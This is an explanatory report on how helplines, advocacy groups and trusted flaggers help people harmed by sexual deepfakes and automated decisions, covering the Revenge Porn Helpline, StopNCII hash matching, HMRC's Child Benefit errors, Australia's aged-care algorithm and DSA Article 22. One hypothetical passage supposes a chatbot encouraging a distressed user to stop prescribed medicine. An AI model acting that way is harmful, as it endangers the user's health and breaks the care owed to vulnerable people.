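# Helplines, advocacy groups and trusted flaggers as first responders for people harmed by AI systems

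## Who helps first when an AI system harms someone?

An intermediary organisation is a non-state, usually non-profit body that connects a harmed person with the company, agency or court that can put things right. Charities, campaign groups and free legal services have done this work for crime victims and benefit claimants for decades. They now also hear from people harmed by AI systems or much simpler software, such as a woman who finds a fake sexual video of herself or a parent whose payments stop because records in two databases don't match. Most of these organisations did not start with AI in mind. Britain's Revenge Porn Helpline opened in 2015, about two years before the word "deepfake" appeared, and now handles synthetic images as well as real ones.

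### Two people and the doors they try

More than twenty pornographic deepfake images and videos of the British broadcaster Narinder Kaur have circulated on X despite her repeated reports to the police, according to Tech Times UK's *I Felt Utterly Degraded* (2026). A sexual deepfake is a synthetic sexual image or video of a real person, made without consent. It is one form of intimate image abuse, which means making, sharing or threatening to share sexual images of someone without consent, whether real or synthetic. The legal definition of "intimate" can exclude images that victims consider intimate. Mortimer's *Revenge Porn Helpline Annual Report 2025* mentions women who normally wear a hijab and ask for help with pictures of themselves bareheaded, which fall outside the British definition.

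Tina Pearson, a childminder from East Yorkshire, lost her Child Benefit, a state payment to people raising children. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, suspended it over foreign travel. "I haven't left the country in three years, I don't have a passport," she said, according to GB News' *HMRC warning*. HMRC had been comparing Child Benefit records with Home Office travel data to find claimants who had moved abroad, according to *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit*, from the Belfast news site The Detail. The site's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that the travel data included unused airline bookings. These can't explain Pearson's case, because she had booked nothing, so the data or the matching must also have failed in some other way.

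Pearson's case is an example of an automated decision, which is a decision about a person that software makes or largely determines. The software can be anything from a fixed formula to a machine-learning model. HMRC's comparison of two sets of records is simple, and many people would not call it AI, but the parent who opens the letter has the same problem whether or not it counts as AI.

The obvious place for someone in Kaur's position to start is the platform. She can send it a notice, which is a report that a specific item on its service is illegal or breaks its rules. She needs the link and a reason, but not a lawyer. She also doesn't need to prove that AI made the picture, as Mimikama's *Hilfe bei sexualisierten Deepfakes*, a German-language first-aid site for victims, notes. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 regulation, sets the duties of online services,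 including how they handle illegal content. Article 16 covers notices, and a national regulator in each member state, the Digital Services Coordinator, enforces the regulation there. The DSA doesn't apply in Britain, but Britain's Online Safety Act also sets out how reporting tools must work (Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin, *There is literally zero funding*, 2026).

Filling in the form is easier than dealing with a platform that refuses or doesn't answer, because the victim then has to find a person to argue with. Article 12 of the DSA requires a contact point that users can reach directly and electronically. HateAid (2026), a Berlin non-profit that supports victims of online abuse, complained in February that women risked getting a postal address in Ireland or Cyprus instead. According to Mortimer, some platforms, mostly based overseas, refuse removal requests.

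Victims can also go to the police, and since February 2026 making a fake intimate image of someone without consent has been a crime in England and Wales. In October 2026, however, the campaign group #NotYourPorn, the Centre for Women's Justice and the law firm Leigh Day filed a super-complaint, a procedure through which designated organisations can challenge a pattern of failure in policing. According to #NotYourPorn's *Super-complaint*, officers told many victims to gather the evidence themselves, and some had to ask friends or relatives to download and screenshot the images. Testimony that campaigners collect will lean towards bad experiences, and the criminal route does sometimes work. Anna Emmett Martin's brother-in-law went to prison for two years and two months over deepfakes of her (Talker News, *Woman victim of deepfake porn by family member helps change law*, 2026). But a conviction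 does not by itself remove copies from other people's servers.

Regulators are of little help to someone who urgently needs an image taken down. Ofcom, which enforces the Online Safety Act, supervises how platforms run their systems and does not rule on individual posts. In the EU, a user can complain to the Digital Services Coordinator that a platform has broken the DSA. The complaint may lead to an inquiry into the platform, but the process is not meant for emergencies.

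A court can order a removal if the victim has money, patience and a defendant she can find, but uploaders are often anonymous. A woman whose intimate images have spread online thousands of times since 2023 is suing Google because people can find them there linked to her real name, according to HateAid's *#NotYourBusiness*. She is a client of HateAid, which offers counselling and pays the legal costs of some victims, as it explains in its *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung des zivilrechtlichen und strafrechtlichen Schutzes*, a comment on a German draft law against digital violence.

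Pearson's options for getting help have similar names but work differently. Instead of a platform, she faces HMRC, which made the decision, holds the file and is the first to judge her objection. She has to show that a journey never happened. If HMRC upholds its decision, she can appeal to an independent tribunal. The police have no help to offer her, because people in her position are the ones suspected. The Detail reported that families in Northern Ireland who had taken cheaper flights from Dublin were accused of fraud.

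The National Audit Office, which audits British government spending, examined HMRC's scheme to reduce Child Benefit fraud. Its head, Gareth Davies, found that HMRC had failed to balance catching fraud against the effects on claimants, according to the office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*. An audit like this can change a scheme, but it does not reopen individual claimants' cases.

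Pearson needs redress, meaning whatever puts a harm right: removal, correction, repayment, compensation, an explanation or an apology. HMRC did provide some. It told a parliamentary committee that where it confirmed people were still eligible, it apologised, reinstated their awards and backdated the payments, though backdating does not undo a rent payment that a family missed in the meantime.

Waiting does more damage when the decision is about care. Australia assesses older people for home support with a tool whose rules-based algorithm sorts them into funding levels, according to *Aged care single assessment system* from the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO). Graham Crossan, 80, has advanced motor neurone disease and relies on a ventilator and a feeding tube. He expected the highest level of home support, but the government refused him any increase. No human decision-maker can override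 the tool's output, and anyone challenging it must post a letter to an official in South Australia within 28 days and expect to wait up to 90 days for a reply, according to HelloCare's *Algorithm denies Melbourne man with MND critical home care funding* (2026). John Wilson, 91, was approved for generous funding, but the algorithm gave him a low priority and officials told his family to expect a ten-month wait. He died in late April 2026, three weeks before the money came through, SBS News' *Never seen anything so complicated* (2026) reported.

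In October 2026 Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. A review route for exceptional circumstances, which the government expects to open in January 2027 according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), will come too late for Wilson's family.

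A person can get stuck even if none of these institutions acts maliciously. The platform decides about a link, the police about a suspect, the regulator about a company's conduct and the tribunal about an appeal in the proper form. None of them is responsible for helping the person from one institution to the next, so intermediary organisations do this. Mimikama's contact form asks where the image appeared and at which step the victim needs help, and it expressly invites people whose report a platform has already rejected. One organisation that Sekwenz and colleagues interviewed hears from "someone I guess that tried everything they could before".

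That explains why people turn to a charity, but it is little evidence of how many do. Many presumably get a picture taken down or a payment back with a single form, without any charity hearing about it.

### Kinds of organisation

A helpline takes individual cases by phone, email or chat and gives advice, support or direct help. The Revenge Porn Helpline, for instance, explains the law and how to save evidence, reports images for removal, and refers callers for legal or emotional support.

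An advocacy group works for a class of people more than for a single client. It collects and publishes testimony, lobbies for changes in law or practice, and files complaints, as #NotYourPorn did over policing. In Australian aged care, though, "advocate" also means someone who helps one older person deal with the system. When the Australian government added a way to escalate complex cases, the Older Persons Advocacy Network asked for independent advocates of this kind to be part of the process, according to Aged Care Guide.

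A legal-aid office gives free or low-cost legal advice and, if it takes the case, represents the person before a tribunal or court. In some countries the state runs legal-aid offices, which are then not intermediary organisations in the sense used here, though their clients may not notice the difference.

A trusted flagger is an organisation whose notices platforms must handle before those from ordinary users. A Digital Services Coordinator grants the status under Article 22 of the DSA, and it covers illegal content within a field of expertise that the organisation declares in advance. Helplines and campaign groups can both hold the status alongside their ordinary work, but a trusted flagger does not necessarily offer a service for victims. Many of the seven trusted flaggers that Sekwenz and colleagues interviewed did not routinely respond to the public and instead searched for illegal material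 themselves. Others had always worked from users' reports and continued to do so.

| | Helpline | Advocacy group | Legal-aid office | Trusted flagger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise the person | Yes, its main work | Some do | Yes, on the law | Only if it also takes individual cases |
| Report items to platforms | Often | Sometimes | Sometimes, by legal letter | Yes, with priority in its field |
| Litigate | Rarely; it refers people on | Sometimes supports a case | Yes | Not as part of the status |
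| Campaign | Often | Yes, its main work | Sometimes | Not as part of the status |
| Collect evidence | Helps the person save it | Across many cases | For the client's case | For each notice |
| Order a removal | No | No | No | No |
| Reverse a decision | No | No | No | No |

The bodies in the last two rows can provide or order a remedy. A platform can remove an image, or a court can order it to. An agency can correct its own decision, or a tribunal can overturn it. An intermediary organisation can only persuade these bodies, though expertise, a well-prepared file or the prospect of a lawsuit may help.

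For the same reason, "first responder" here describes a function, not a legal status. Unlike police officers, who act under statutory powers and duties, a helpline has no special powers, may be closed at the weekend, and can turn a case away. Mimikama calls its service digital first aid and sends anyone in immediate danger to the emergency number. Trusted flaggers do have legal status, but it governs how platforms treat their notices and gives victims no right to their help.

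### Where the harm sits

How much an intermediary can achieve depends less on the technology involved than on where the thing that has to change is kept.

Harmful content such as a sexual deepfake is hosted on a third party's service at a web address, and anyone who knows the address can report it, including the victim, a friend, a charity or a stranger who searches for such material. The platform usually did not make the image and can delete it without admitting fault. One organisation can therefore report links for many people at once, and it makes sense to give its notices a faster queue. Reporting works less well when people share images by email or private message, where outsiders cannot see them, or when the same image appears on many sites, each of which needs a separate report. Mortimer warns that victims of synthetic images often do not know the images exist and so cannot report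 them.

A decision harm is recorded in an institution's file, where outsiders cannot see it or fix it by sending a notice. Normally the person concerned, or a representative they have authorised, has to contest it. They have to show that the data, the rule or the way the agency applied it was wrong, usually before a deadline and to the same body that made the mistake. A helper therefore needs to know what went into the decision. Under Australia's new escalation route, assessors can change what they enter into the aged-care tool, but the algorithm still determines the funding, according to Aged Care Guide, so an advocate there has to argue about the inputs.

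Platforms as well as governments can cause decision harms, for example by wrongly shutting down someone's account. Sekwenz and colleagues found that some trusted flaggers help owners of credible accounts get them back. The kind of help someone needs also doesn't necessarily depend on whether AI was involved. A generator made the fake images of Kaur, but the route to removing them is much the same as for a stolen photograph.

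Harm from an AI tool itself fits neither route. If a chatbot encourages a distressed user to stop taking prescribed medicine, there is no post to report, and the company that runs the service also produced the words. There is also no decision about the user to appeal and no file to correct. Deleting the conversation would destroy the evidence without helping the user. The user can still complain to the company, take the case to a regulator that has power over the product, or sue, but a helpline worker has no equivalent of an image takedown to offer.

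## What does a helpline do when someone reports a sexual deepfake?

A sexual deepfake is a file that somebody can delete, unlike a chatbot's bad advice, and helplines already had a routine for getting intimate pictures deleted before AI image generators became common. The online-safety charity South West Grid for Learning (SWGfL) runs the Revenge Porn Helpline for adults in the UK. The helpline gives people the same steps whether the picture is faked or real, according to its *Deepfakes edited or altered sexual images*.

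Suppose an old colleague sends a woman in Leeds a link to a pornography site, where someone has posted four nude pictures of her generated from her holiday photos. She doesn't know who did it or where else the pictures are.

### Intake, evidence and the law

She can phone on weekdays between 10 am and 4 pm or send an email, which is how two-thirds of direct clients first make contact. Outside those hours, a chatbot called Reiya can guide her through the advice pages. SWGfL launched Reiya in 2022, after finding that 60% of enquiries came in the evening or at weekends.

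A female practitioner takes the case. The woman doesn't have to give her full name, and staff share nothing with other professionals without her permission unless they believe that a child is at risk or that she is a vulnerable adult, according to the Revenge Porn Helpline's *What to expect when you contact the helpline*. If she leaves a voicemail, she should name a safe time to call back. The perpetrator may be with her when the helpline calls, since Mortimer reports that a current or former partner was responsible in 53% of women's cases in 2025.

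The practitioner also has to ask how old she was in the pictures. Staff cannot legally view sexual images of anyone under 18, so they refer those cases elsewhere, often to the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that gets child sexual abuse images removed. With a fake, what matters is presumably how old she looks, so the helpline could have to refer an adult victim elsewhere if the nude was made from an old school photo.

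The helpline does not provide counselling, so staff have to refer callers who are thinking of suicide elsewhere quickly. According to Papachristou's *Revenge Porn Helpline 2024 Report*, staff referred 74 people in severe distress or with suicidal thoughts to Samaritans, a crisis support charity, in 2024. They tell anyone in immediate physical danger to call 999. Clients mentioned suicidal thoughts 50 times in 2025, down from 83 the year before, but mentions of an existing mental illness getting worse rose from 111 to 225. Staff only began recording these effects in 2024 and depend on what clients choose to tell them, so neither change reliably shows how victims are doing.

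The woman in Leeds wants the pictures gone tonight, but they are also evidence that someone posted them. The Revenge Porn Helpline's *What to do if you have had intimate images shared online* advises people to take screenshots that include the web address, the date and time, and any details of who posted the pictures. A client who wants a prosecution should contact the police before anyone reports the pictures to the site, because removing them quickly can destroy evidence.

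Other services give different advice. The Cyber Helpline, another British service for victims of online crime, says in *How to Preserve Digital Evidence and Report Cybercrime* that people need not save explicit images and should record only the criminal's behaviour, such as threats, usernames and payment demands. That works for blackmail, where the messages prove the crime, but less well for an anonymous upload with no messages, where the page showing the picture may be the only evidence. Gwent Police warn people not to screenshot anything that might show someone under 18, since even saving it could be an offence, and they accept reports without evidence.

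The practitioner asks where the client lives and where the crime happened, because the law differs between England and Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland. In England and Wales, sharing a faked intimate image has been an explicit offence since 31 January 2024, but making one has been an offence only since 6 February 2026. The date a victim finds out can matter too. In June 2025, British MPs on the Women and Equalities Committee complained to a justice minister about the time limits then planned (*Government's response to WEC's NCII report*, 2025). Under those limits, if a woman discovered a deepfake nine months after the man who made it had shared it, he could still be prosecuted for making it, but magistrates could no longer try him for sharing it, which the committee considered arguably more serious.

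The site's own rules usually matter more than the criminal law in getting the pictures removed. Most social media platforms and reputable adult sites forbid intimate images shared without consent. But a moderator can't tell from a picture whether the person in it consented. The committee made the same point when it compared these images with child abuse material, which an analyst can identify by looking. The notice therefore has to state that the woman in the picture did not agree to it. Before making such images became an offence, platforms often treated AI-generated sexual images of adults as legal, according to SWGfL's *Responding to AI misuse and “Undressing” Images on Social Media*. The new offence should make that position harder to defend in Britain.

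### Finding the copies and asking for removal

The staff need one or two direct links to start. To find more copies, they can run a reverse image search, which looks for the same picture elsewhere, or use facial-recognition software. The client sends a selfie, and the software searches the internet for similar faces and returns links, according to the Revenge Porn Helpline's *Reporting to adult sites*. A face search should suit deepfakes because the face is normally the only part of the picture that is the victim's. It can find versions with a different body or background that a search for the original picture would miss.

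The search can also turn up things she did not want to know about. The staff leave the decision to her and recommend that she not go through the results alone. If a social worker or another professional contacts the helpline for her, she has to sign a consent form before the staff search for or report anything. Even a good search can't reach every page. Many forums where people trade these images have moved behind logins and paywalls, Mortimer explained in Forensic Focus' *Sophie Mortimer, Revenge Porn Helpline Manager, SWGfL*, an interview with a site for digital investigators.

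The helpline's template notice for people who report for themselves is short. It identifies the images, says that the sender did not consent and that sharing them is illegal in the UK, and asks the site to remove the pictures and their thumbnails and confirm afterwards. The helpline tells people to be polite, leave out the full story, use a throwaway email address, and give the URL of the individual image if the page also shows other women. Some sites ask for a passport or a photo of the sender holding it, and the helpline strongly advises against sending either. Helpline staff can send the notice instead, which most people would probably prefer to dealing with a pornography site themselves.

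They can also report the accounts behind the pictures. In 2024 they reported 857 social media accounts and got 674 removed, but many perpetrators opened new ones.

If the site ignores the notice, the practitioner can write to the company that hosts it. The helpline warns clients that hosts can't remove individual items from a customer's site, though they are more likely than a victim to be in direct contact with its owners. Often nobody replies. Sites built to share images without consent may ignore requests, according to the Revenge Porn Helpline's *What to do when your content cannot be removed*. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours, but a site that has ignored the helpline for years may well ignore British law too.

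The remaining step is to make the pictures harder to find. She can use forms on Google, Bing and Yahoo to ask them to drop a page from the results for her name. Once a page is dropped, anyone with the link can still open it, but an employer who searches for her name won't see it. She can also set an alert that emails her when her name or the gallery's title appears somewhere new.

The staff also refer many clients elsewhere. In 2025 they suggested a mental-health service in 23% of direct cases and legal advice in 14%. They cannot report a crime to the police for a client. Of 320 clients who told the helpline that they had been to the police, 244 (76%) described a negative experience, such as an unsympathetic officer, no action, or language that blamed them. The share was 79% in 2024. People whom the police helped promptly have less reason to contact a helpline, so the true share among all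 victims is probably lower, though it could still be high.

The police and the helpline are trying to improve this with a joint reporting process, according to the National Police Chiefs' Council's *Police work with the Revenge Porn Helpline* (2025). The police are also exploring whether investigators and prosecutors could work from a description of an image, so that fewer people have to see it.

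### How StopNCII.org blocks a known picture

Even if the site deletes all four pictures, someone may have saved them. StopNCII.org, a free tool from SWGfL and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, is meant to stop them from being uploaded again. NCII stands for non-consensual intimate images. The tool uses hash matching, which compares short digital fingerprints of files, so a platform can find a known image without anyone sharing the image itself.

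The woman selects the pictures on her own phone or computer, up to twenty at a time. Software on the device calculates a fingerprint, or hash, of each one. Only the hash leaves her device, so nobody at StopNCII.org sees the pictures. She gets a case number and a PIN with which she can check or withdraw the case. StopNCII.org adds the hashes to a bank and shares them with participating companies, which compare them with what people upload. If one matches, the company reviews the picture under its own rules and decides whether to remove it.

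According to StopNCII.org's *FAQ*, the tool uses PDQ or PhotoDNA for photos and MD5 for videos. PDQ reduces a photo to a 256-bit hash that describes its broad pattern of light and dark, and software compares two photos by counting the bits that differ. Unrelated photos differ in about 128 bits, while a resized or compressed copy differs in only a few, so a platform can set a cut-off, commonly around 31, and treat anything below it as the same picture. Cropping a photo or adding a filter can still prevent a match. MD5 works on the exact contents of a file, so changing a single byte produces an unrelated hash, and trimming a second off a video prevents a match. StopNCII.org advises people to also hash a few screenshots of a video to catch its thumbnail.

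New fakes are a bigger problem for hash matching than cropped copies. The person who made the four pictures can feed the same holiday photo into the generator again and get a different pose and body. Unless the result happens to look very much like one of the old pictures, its hash won't be close to any in the bank. The victim also needs a copy of a picture before she can hash it, a limit mentioned in Engadget's *Google will upgrade its revenge porn defenses*. This is a bigger obstacle with fakes she has never seen. Narinder Kaur, for example, would need a copy of every deepfake of her on X. X takes part in StopNCII.org, so the hashes could help against those files, but not against new fakes.

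Sites that don't take part never receive the hashes. The partners include Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Reddit, OnlyFans, Pornhub, Snapchat and, since November 2025, Bluesky. Google said in September 2025 that it was testing the hashes and expected to start using them within months, according to The Star's *Google plans partnership to fight nonconsensual images* (2025). Google could then drop images from its search results even when the sites hosting them refuse to join. The hashes can't be used to find images in encrypted messages. Private channels such as email, WhatsApp and direct messages made up 19.6% of the places where the helpline's clients found their images in 2025.

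By December 2024 people had created over a million hashes, and participating platforms had identified and blocked more than 27,000 images, or fewer than three for every hundred hashes. This low rate may not mean the scheme works poorly, because many people hash a picture when someone is threatening to post it, and if it is never posted, there is nothing to block. The figures don't show how many of the unmatched images were never posted and how many were uploaded to sites outside the scheme. *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (UK Safer Internet Centre, 2025) reports that the total had reached two million images by November 2025. These images can still appear on most of the internet, because only participating platforms block them.

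### How many pictures stay online?

The helpline recorded 24,786 reports in 2025, 11% more than in 2024. Only 4,390 were direct contacts by phone or email, about seventeen per working day. The other 20,396 were chatbot sessions. Mortimer's text also gives the total as 24,765, but that is a misprint, since the two parts add up to 24,786. A chatbot session doesn't necessarily come from someone the helpline can help. In 2024 the chatbot's most visited advice page was for people outside the UK.

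The staff reported 20,841 images for removal on behalf of clients who came in 2025, and another 4,165 for people whose cases had started earlier. Mortimer writes that over 94% of "these images" have come down, but it is unclear whether she means only the new cases or both groups. Up to 1,250 images are still online if she means only the new cases, and up to 1,500 if she means both.

Mortimer gives an average of 10.9 images per woman, but that seems to divide the images among all 1,890 women who contacted the staff, including those who had received only threats. About 30% of the women had had images shared. If nearly all the reported images were of them, each had about 36 on average, and a 94% success rate would leave each with about two. In practice the failures are probably concentrated, so that some women get everything removed while others have many images left on a site that never replies.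 Mortimer acknowledges that any remaining image continues to cause distress.

These figures also come from the helpline's own systems, so the helpline is assessing its own performance. The percentage covers only images that somebody found and staff reported, which leaves out pictures in private chats and undiscovered copies. It also doesn't show how many images would have come down if the victim alone had complained. Images counted as removed may reappear, and Papachristou described many resurfacing as people kept resharing them. In 2024, staff reported 61,213 images from older cases, nearly fifteen times as many as in 2025, which suggests that a few very big cases can dominate the yearly numbers.

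Publicity can inflate the numbers further. SWGfL's press summary, *Revenge Porn Helpline Handles Record Number of Cases in 2025*, credits the service with removing more than 450,000 images since 2015. In Mortimer's report, 450,000 is the number of images reported, and over 90% of those were removed, so the summary could overstate removals by as many as 45,000.

Even with these deductions, many thousands of pictures were removed after staff asked, and the 2025 removal rate was higher than the 90.9% the helpline published for 2024.

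### Why did only 63 people report a shared deepfake?

The helpline counted 63 reports in 2025 of someone sharing synthetic sexual images, up from 58 in 2024. Those 63 reports were about 1.3% of the 4,794 problems that direct clients raised, a small share given that this kind of abuse now takes only an app and a clothed photo.

Mortimer's explanation is that most victims don't know the images exist. A man who posts a real photo of his ex-partner often wants her, or people she knows, to see it. People who make fakes, she argues, more often want approval from their peers, the "best" picture, or their own gratification, none of which requires the woman to know. This is a plausible account of how the images circulate, but a helpline can't easily check it, because people who don't know about an image can't report it.

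The helpline's figures on voyeurism, meaning secret filming, offer a rough comparison. Those victims often don't know about the images either, and many mention only in passing, while asking for help with shared pictures, that they didn't know they were being filmed. Staff still recorded 254 such cases in 2024 and a similar number in 2025, about four times as many as deepfakes, so people who are unaware of an image at first can still reach the helpline in some numbers once it surfaces. Reports of voyeurism also more than quadrupled between 2023 and 2024. Secret filming is unlikely to have grown that much in a year, so changes in what victims disclose, or in how staff record it, probably account for much of the rise. The deepfake count may depend just as heavily on disclosure and record-keeping.

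The helpline's figures probably leave out some deepfake victims because of how it defines its work. It can't help girls under 18, so a case in which a classmate makes a fake nude of a schoolgirl will normally go to another service. The figures also seem to exclude the chatbot's 20,396 sessions. If a blackmailer threatens to share a faked picture, staff may log the case as sextortion (blackmail over sexual images), of which they had 1,059 cases. The Revenge Porn Helpline's *How can we help you?* lists five main areas of help, from shared images to upskirting, and doesn't mention deepfakes. A woman who knows that her picture is fake and that no ex-partner is involved might reasonably conclude that a service called the Revenge Porn Helpline isn't for her.

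Victims who do know about their images rarely call a helpline either. Papachristou reports an SWGfL estimate that 1.42% of adult women in the UK, or about 370,000, experience some kind of intimate image abuse each year. In 2025, 1,890 women contacted the helpline directly, roughly one for every 200 estimated victims. The estimate is an extrapolation and could be far off. But even if it were five times too high, most victims would be missing from the caseload, and many of them must know about their images. Shame, distrust of the process, and not knowing the service exists would keep deepfake victims away as well.

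Pakistan's Digital Rights Foundation recorded 1,132 cases of abuse by male perpetrators through its Digital Security Helpline in 2025, according to iKNOW Politics, a website about women in politics. The foundation linked a rise in anonymous abuse to fake profiles and AI-generated content. The published summary doesn't count deepfakes separately, so the total can't be compared with the British figure of 63. The summary suggests that some victims of AI-generated material know about it, because harassers often want their targets to see it.

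Searching for images and counting them, without waiting for victims to call, works for child abuse material. The IWF's analysts search for it themselves and can recognise it by sight, so they can count a picture even if the child doesn't know about it. An analyst who finds a sexual picture of an adult usually can't tell whether she agreed to it, and may not know who she is. A large count of adult deepfakes would show that the images are common, but not that the women in them are unaware. The count could be just as high if thousands of them knew and saw no point in calling. To find out, someone would have to identify women in the pictures and ask them, which would mean breaking the news to those who didn't know.

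Mortimer is probably right about a good share of the missing cases, particularly the fakes that men trade among themselves. But we can't tell from the 63 how common sexual deepfakes are, or how many victims would want help if they knew where to ask.

### Images from other cultures and helplines in other countries

The helpline received 39 reports of culturally sensitive images in 2025 and 35 in 2024. This small group includes pictures of women without their usual hijab, which British law does not count as intimate. An image editor can remove a headscarf as easily as a dress. *Tackling Intimate Image Abuse Through Policy and Practice*, from the English charity Changing Lives, cites research on racially minoritised victims of sexual exploitation which found that abusers use such cultural and religious values to control and blackmail women.

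The Women and Equalities Committee proposed extending the legal definition to pictures of people without the religious or cultural clothing they commonly wear in public, if they could reasonably expect privacy at the time. SWGfL's *UK Government Rejects Recommendations to Tackle NCII Abuse* reports that the government rejected or partly rejected 14 of the committee's 19 recommendations, and Mortimer still describes these images as outside the legal standard. StopNCII.org doesn't accept them either, because it takes only nude, semi-nude or sexual pictures. A practitioner can still ask a platform to remove such an image under its privacy or harassment rules, if it has suitable ones, but can't call the image illegal. StopNCII.org suggests that victims speak to a partner organisation in their own country, where staff are more likely to understand immediately why the picture is dangerous.

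SWGfL is trying to share some of its tools with non-profits abroad. Its Global Clearing Centre, a pilot with the British Foreign Office announced by early December 2025, trains these groups and helps them share hashes and web addresses, according to SWGfL's *Introducing the Global Clearing Centre*. The first four partners were #StopFisha in France, the Digital Rights Foundation in Pakistan, the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative in the United States, and the Action Against Child Sexual Abuse Initiative in Nigeria. Each already handled its own cases, but many such groups lack technical training and fast ways to get content removed.

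The most useful change for deepfakes may be that partner organisations can enter hashes directly. Ordinarily only the person in a picture can submit it to StopNCII.org, and she needs a copy. A partner that finds a fake could hash it while the victim is still too frightened to look at it, or before she has heard of it. Hashing it before she knows is in some tension with the helpline's practice of letting clients decide whether to search for further copies, although presumably few women would object to blocking a fake nude of themselves.

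Direct entry doesn't help with sites that don't use the hashes, and Mortimer's account of the pilot covers training and support but doesn't include the number of images removed. If the bank keeps its present rules, the Pakistani foundation could enter a fake nude of a client but not a picture of her without her headscarf, even if that picture was the one putting her in danger.

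## How do organisations get a priority channel to platforms?

Hash matching only stops pictures that somebody has already fingerprinted. For a new fake, someone has to send the platform a notice and wait for a moderator or software to review it. Some organisations have a priority channel, which is any route through which a platform handles selected organisations' notices before those of ordinary users. Platforms set up many of these channels themselves and choose who can use them. Since February 2024, the Digital Services Act has also required platforms to prioritise notices from organisations chosen by a national regulator.

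### Channels by invitation

A voluntary flagger scheme is a priority channel that exists by agreement with a platform, not by law. YouTube started one in 2012 and invited users whose reports had mostly been accurate to join alongside charities and government agencies. It dropped the individual volunteers ten years later, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube is axing all individual volunteers from its Trusted Flagger program* (2022).

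YouTube now calls the scheme its Priority Flagger program. There is no open application, so an organisation has to approach its local contact at YouTube or Google, and Google decides which ones to invite. YouTube looks for organisations that have expertise in at least one area of its rules and report often with a high accuracy rate. Members attend a training session and accept a non-disclosure agreement. They then get a web form for reporting, earlier review of their reports and some information about the decisions. Moderators apply the same rules to their reports as to anyone else's. YouTube can remove a member that reports too little, and it can refuse an organisation or suspend the whole program at its sole discretion.

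The program only covers videos that break YouTube's own rules. A charity that thinks a video breaks national law has to report it through a different form. This limit matters less for sexual deepfakes than for most content, since the big platforms generally ban them.

Google gives copyright owners much better tools for finding and reporting copies of their work than helplines have for fake nudes. One program lets owners with a good track record submit thousands of notices a day, and another lets them search YouTube's public videos for their own material and report the matches in bulk. Google and YouTube list neither feature for the charities and agencies in the Priority Flagger program. Part of the reason may be that a film studio can show what it owns, while a charity has to explain each time that the person in a picture did not consent.

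Meta's equivalent for Facebook and Instagram is the Trusted Partner program. In February 2023 it had 465 member organisations in 122 countries, ranging from small groups in war zones to international human rights organisations, according to Internews' *Safety at Stake* (2023). Internews, a member of the program, is a non-profit that supports independent media. It interviewed or surveyed 24 partners it already knew, about 5% of the total, after Meta declined to tell the others about the review. The sample may therefore favour partners on good terms with Internews, but those interviewed or surveyed described the same procedures in many countries.

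Meta chooses its Trusted Partners and does not pay them. It looks for organisations with experience in monitoring social media, an interest in its rules and a commitment to user safety, according to Meta's *Bringing local context to our global standards* (2023). It doesn't publish a list of partners, and Internews accepts that there are good security reasons for this, since some work under authoritarian governments. Partners report death and rape threats, hacked accounts, people impersonating journalists, and accounts that Meta has wrongly shut down. Meta's operations staff refer reports that fall into a grey area to the team that writes the rules, according to Meta's *Measuring Performance of the Trusted Partner Channel* (2025).

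Some partners influence which posts a platform removes, as well as how soon it reviews their reports. Under its policy on misinformation and harm, Meta relies on partners to judge whether a post is false and could cause imminent harm, and it can use that judgement to remove a post that its other rules allow. YouTube does not formally give its flaggers this role.

The channel was awkward to use when Internews reviewed it. Partners had to use their personal Facebook or Instagram accounts and could report only from a few approved email addresses. A new employee who wrote from an unapproved address got no error message, so some reports were probably lost without anyone noticing. Many partners also passed on reports for groups and individuals that had no channel of their own, so someone whose local charity lacks access may still reach Meta through another organisation. For example, the Digital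 Security Helpline of Access Now, a digital rights group, can escalate cases to Meta outside the partner program.

The most effective channel was often a personal contact at the platform. Many partners messaged someone they knew at Meta on WhatsApp or Signal, or copied that person into the official report to make sure somebody read it. According to Internews, partners with such contacts got much better responses than those who relied on the official route. Jahangir, Vialle and Moses (2024) reported in *More Questions Than Flags* that most civil society groups sending content to platforms used encrypted messaging services, while several groups they spoke to did not know that escalation channels existed. A personal contact costs nothing and needs no application, but it is lost when the employee changes jobs, and a new charity has no obvious way to find one.

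In May 2026 the European Commission published a study of these arrangements. It identified 47 voluntary schemes, of which platforms run 31, civil society groups 12 and governmental organisations four, according to the summary in Radel-Cormann (2026), *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines*. Snapchat and the French gaming site JeuxVideo.com run schemes, as do YouTube and Meta. The schemes most often cover intellectual property, cyber violence and the protection of minors, and cyber violence against women. Operators often choose members by reputation, which favours organisations that platforms have already heard of.

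The European Commission's *Study supporting the implementation of the trusted flaggers mechanism* (2026) used desk research and interviews. These methods find schemes with a name and a manager, but would probably miss informal access, such as a charity worker who has a moderator's phone number. Its count of schemes is also a poor guide to how many organisations have access, because Meta's hundreds of partners count as a single scheme.

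### How Article 22 works

Under Article 22 of the DSA, organisations apply for trusted-flagger status to the Digital Services Coordinator of the member state where they are established. The coordinator, not the platform, decides, according to the final text from the Council of the EU. In *Trusted flaggers*, Ireland's coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, excludes individuals but invites applications from non-profits, trade unions, trade associations, fact-checkers and some public bodies. Only organisations based in the EU can apply, so the Revenge Porn Helpline, a British service, can't become a trusted flagger unless SWGfL sets up an organisation in a member state.

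An applicant must have particular expertise in detecting, identifying and reporting illegal content, be independent of all online platform providers, and report diligently, accurately and objectively.

Applying for trusted flagger status takes a lot of paperwork. Coimisiún na Meán (2024) asks for a completed form, documentary evidence and a declaration signed by an authorised person, and may then ask for more. One organisation that Sekwenz and colleagues interviewed needed six to seven months and more than 200 hours of work by several people. Applicants submit financial and organisational data and show that they have the necessary legal and language skills. One interviewee also had to show that their organisation had taken no more than negligible funding from platforms, which is awkward for charities that platforms help to fund.

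Jahangir and colleagues point out a further obstacle: applicants must show a record of successful reports, which is easiest for groups that already have good access to platforms. Flaggers at a workshop held by Sekwenz and colleagues said that requirements also differ between countries, for instance in how much legal expertise an applicant must prove.

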